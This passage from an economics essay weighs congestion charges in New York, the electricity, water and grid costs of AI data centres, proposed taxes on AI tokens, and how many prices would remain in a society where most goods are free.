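Traffic outside the zone also sped up. On tunnels and other main routes where most drivers were travelling to or from the zone, speeds rose by 6.4 percent. Trips that never came near the zone also became slightly quicker, and they account for most of the total benefit to drivers because there are so many of them. An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, put drivers' gains at $14.3 million a week or more, before counting any benefit from spending the revenue.

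Simpler figures seem to conflict on how the charge affected speed. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that weekday entries between March and mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than a year earlier, with cars, pickups and vans down 7 percent and taxis and hired cars up 2 percent, but the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, its lowest in the public records. Traffic can slow after a charge begins and still be faster than it would have been without one, so the comparison with other cities is better evidence.

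Cook and colleagues found that the charge had no detectable effect on fine-particle pollution, and *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports similar results from the city's health department. Pollution also did not increase near the highways outside the zone, though opponents had feared it would. A charge for using road space is therefore a poor substitute for a charge on exhaust fumes.

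New York's $9 congestion toll isn't a measure of the harm drivers cause. The planned toll was $15 until the governor cut it, and drivers pay the same whether they park at once or circle for hours. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* notes that the law also commits the revenue to public transport instead of sharing it out.

### Electricity and water for data centres

AI services are cheap to use, but together they use a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030.

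The harm from a single AI request is tiny. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and a quarter of a millilitre of water, and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190. At that rate, a million requests do about $6 of damage. Google's emissions figure is lower because it counts the clean power the company buys, and an agent that works all night uses far more than one request. Even so, billing people for the climate damage of each answer would make little sense, and a charge on the power station's fuel would cover the same emissions with far fewer meters.

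Using water does more harm in some places than in others, so a single national charge would not work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023. Punjab pumps roughly 400 times as much groundwater each year, but a data centre that draws from a small aquifer in a dry area can still do serious local damage.

Much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity bills. The official monitor of the power market that covers much of the eastern United States attributed $9.3 billion of one year's costs to data centres. This money went from customers to the owners of power stations. The transfer is unfair to households if they gain nothing in return, but it is not an external cost in Pigou's sense, because the higher price reflects the fact that power has become scarcer.

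The older question of who pays a fixed cost also applies to new power lines. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents each. A data centre then buys another half a billion and needs new lines that cost $30 million a year. If the total cost is spread over all customers, the rate falls to 8.7 cents. If the lines cost $80 million a year instead, it rises to 12 cents. Neuman (2026) reports in *AI data centers* that it is difficult to work out how much households pay or gain.

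The way utilities calculate rates can also hide a saving. Burgess (2026) argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures. In the example with the cheaper lines, a utility that did this would divide $130 million by a billion kilowatt-hours and charge 13 cents instead of 8.7. Burgess works for an energy consultancy, and the argument applies only to utilities whose sales grow faster than their costs.

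Households would also face a rate of 13 cents if the data centre closed and left them to pay for its lines. Utilities and regulators have responded with special tariffs for very large customers. Berkeley researchers found that the number of these tariffs, proposed and in force, has increased sharply since early 2025 (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). Upfront payments and exit fees protect other customers if a data centre shrinks or leaves, and ramp schedules fix how quickly its demand will grow. These tariffs address grid costs, but smoke and carbon would need a separate charge.

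### Taxes on AI tokens

Some proposed taxes on AI are meant to raise revenue rather than reduce pollution. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose studying a tax on the tokens that AI models process, to replace revenue that governments would lose if machines took over jobs. A 10 percent tax would raise 10 cents from each $1 a customer spends on AI. Final consumers would pay the tax, but businesses that use AI to make something else would not. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without data centres would also receive revenue.

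A tax on AI tokens would be the same whether a token was made with solar power at noon or with coal. If AI companies stopped polluting, a charge for harm would rightly fall to zero, but a token tax would have to continue because governments would still need the money. The token tax would also discourage some useful requests that cost almost nothing to answer.

Cheap tokens are also a poor tax base. If the price falls tenfold and people use twice as many, a 10 percent tax raises 80 percent less. Lost jobs could count as a harm that firms ignore, as in the model of the AI layoff trap, but a token tax would apply to a child's maths lessons as well as to software that replaces a clerk.

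### How many prices would be left?

Land, minerals and attention would need a charge as well as pollution and traffic, because land and attention are limited and mines run down. If an AI agent sends a million messages and each takes five seconds to read, people lose about 1,400 hours, worth $28,000 at $20 an hour. A charge of nearly three cents a message would cover that loss. Almost every good uses land, materials, energy, transport or somebody's attention, so a society that priced all of them might end up keeping most of the price system.

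Defenders of free access can reply that the charges could be few, that public bodies could set them openly, and that everyone could get an equal share of the money. The European Union's carbon market, for example, covers around 40 percent of the bloc's emissions without metering households, mainly by requiring permits from about 10,000 power stations and factories. A charge of $190 a tonne on the world's roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy would raise about $7 trillion a year, and less as emissions fell. That is 6 to 7 percent of world output, so many other goods could still be free.

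A charge on fuel works partly by raising the price of goods that use it. If bread is free, a carbon charge gives the bakery a reason to save fuel but doesn't give anyone a reason to take fewer loaves. This hardly matters if a loaf does two cents of harm, but it does matter for a free long-haul flight that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does about $190 of harm. Any rule that makes goods free below a cost threshold should therefore count the external cost as well as the marginal cost. Flights would then keep a price even if robots built and flew the planes at no cost.

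Equal payments also don't satisfy everyone. Canada began charging households for carbon in 2019 and returned most of the money through payments that didn't depend on how much fuel a family used. The country's budget office estimated that most households got back more than they paid in direct charges, but the charge stayed unpopular, and the government ended it in April 2025. In Rajasthan, many farmers would actually lose money, because some people depend much more than others on what is being priced.

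The reply is weakest for land and materials. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so scientists can estimate the harm and a public body can publish one figure. Nobody can work out a single figure this way for a hectare of land or a tonne of steel. As with the two bakery designs, their values would have to come from bids or a planner's equivalent of bids.

The remaining charges could amount to a few corrections or to most of the price system, depending on how large a share of people's resources they take and how many have to be set by bidding. If the only important charges were for carbon, busy roads and a few other harms, people could spend most of their day without paying for anything. If firms still had to bid for land, steel and chips, production would depend on prices even if the goods in shops were free. Rebound could also add to the charges, since a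 good that does little harm at today's level of use may need one if people use ten times as much once it is free.
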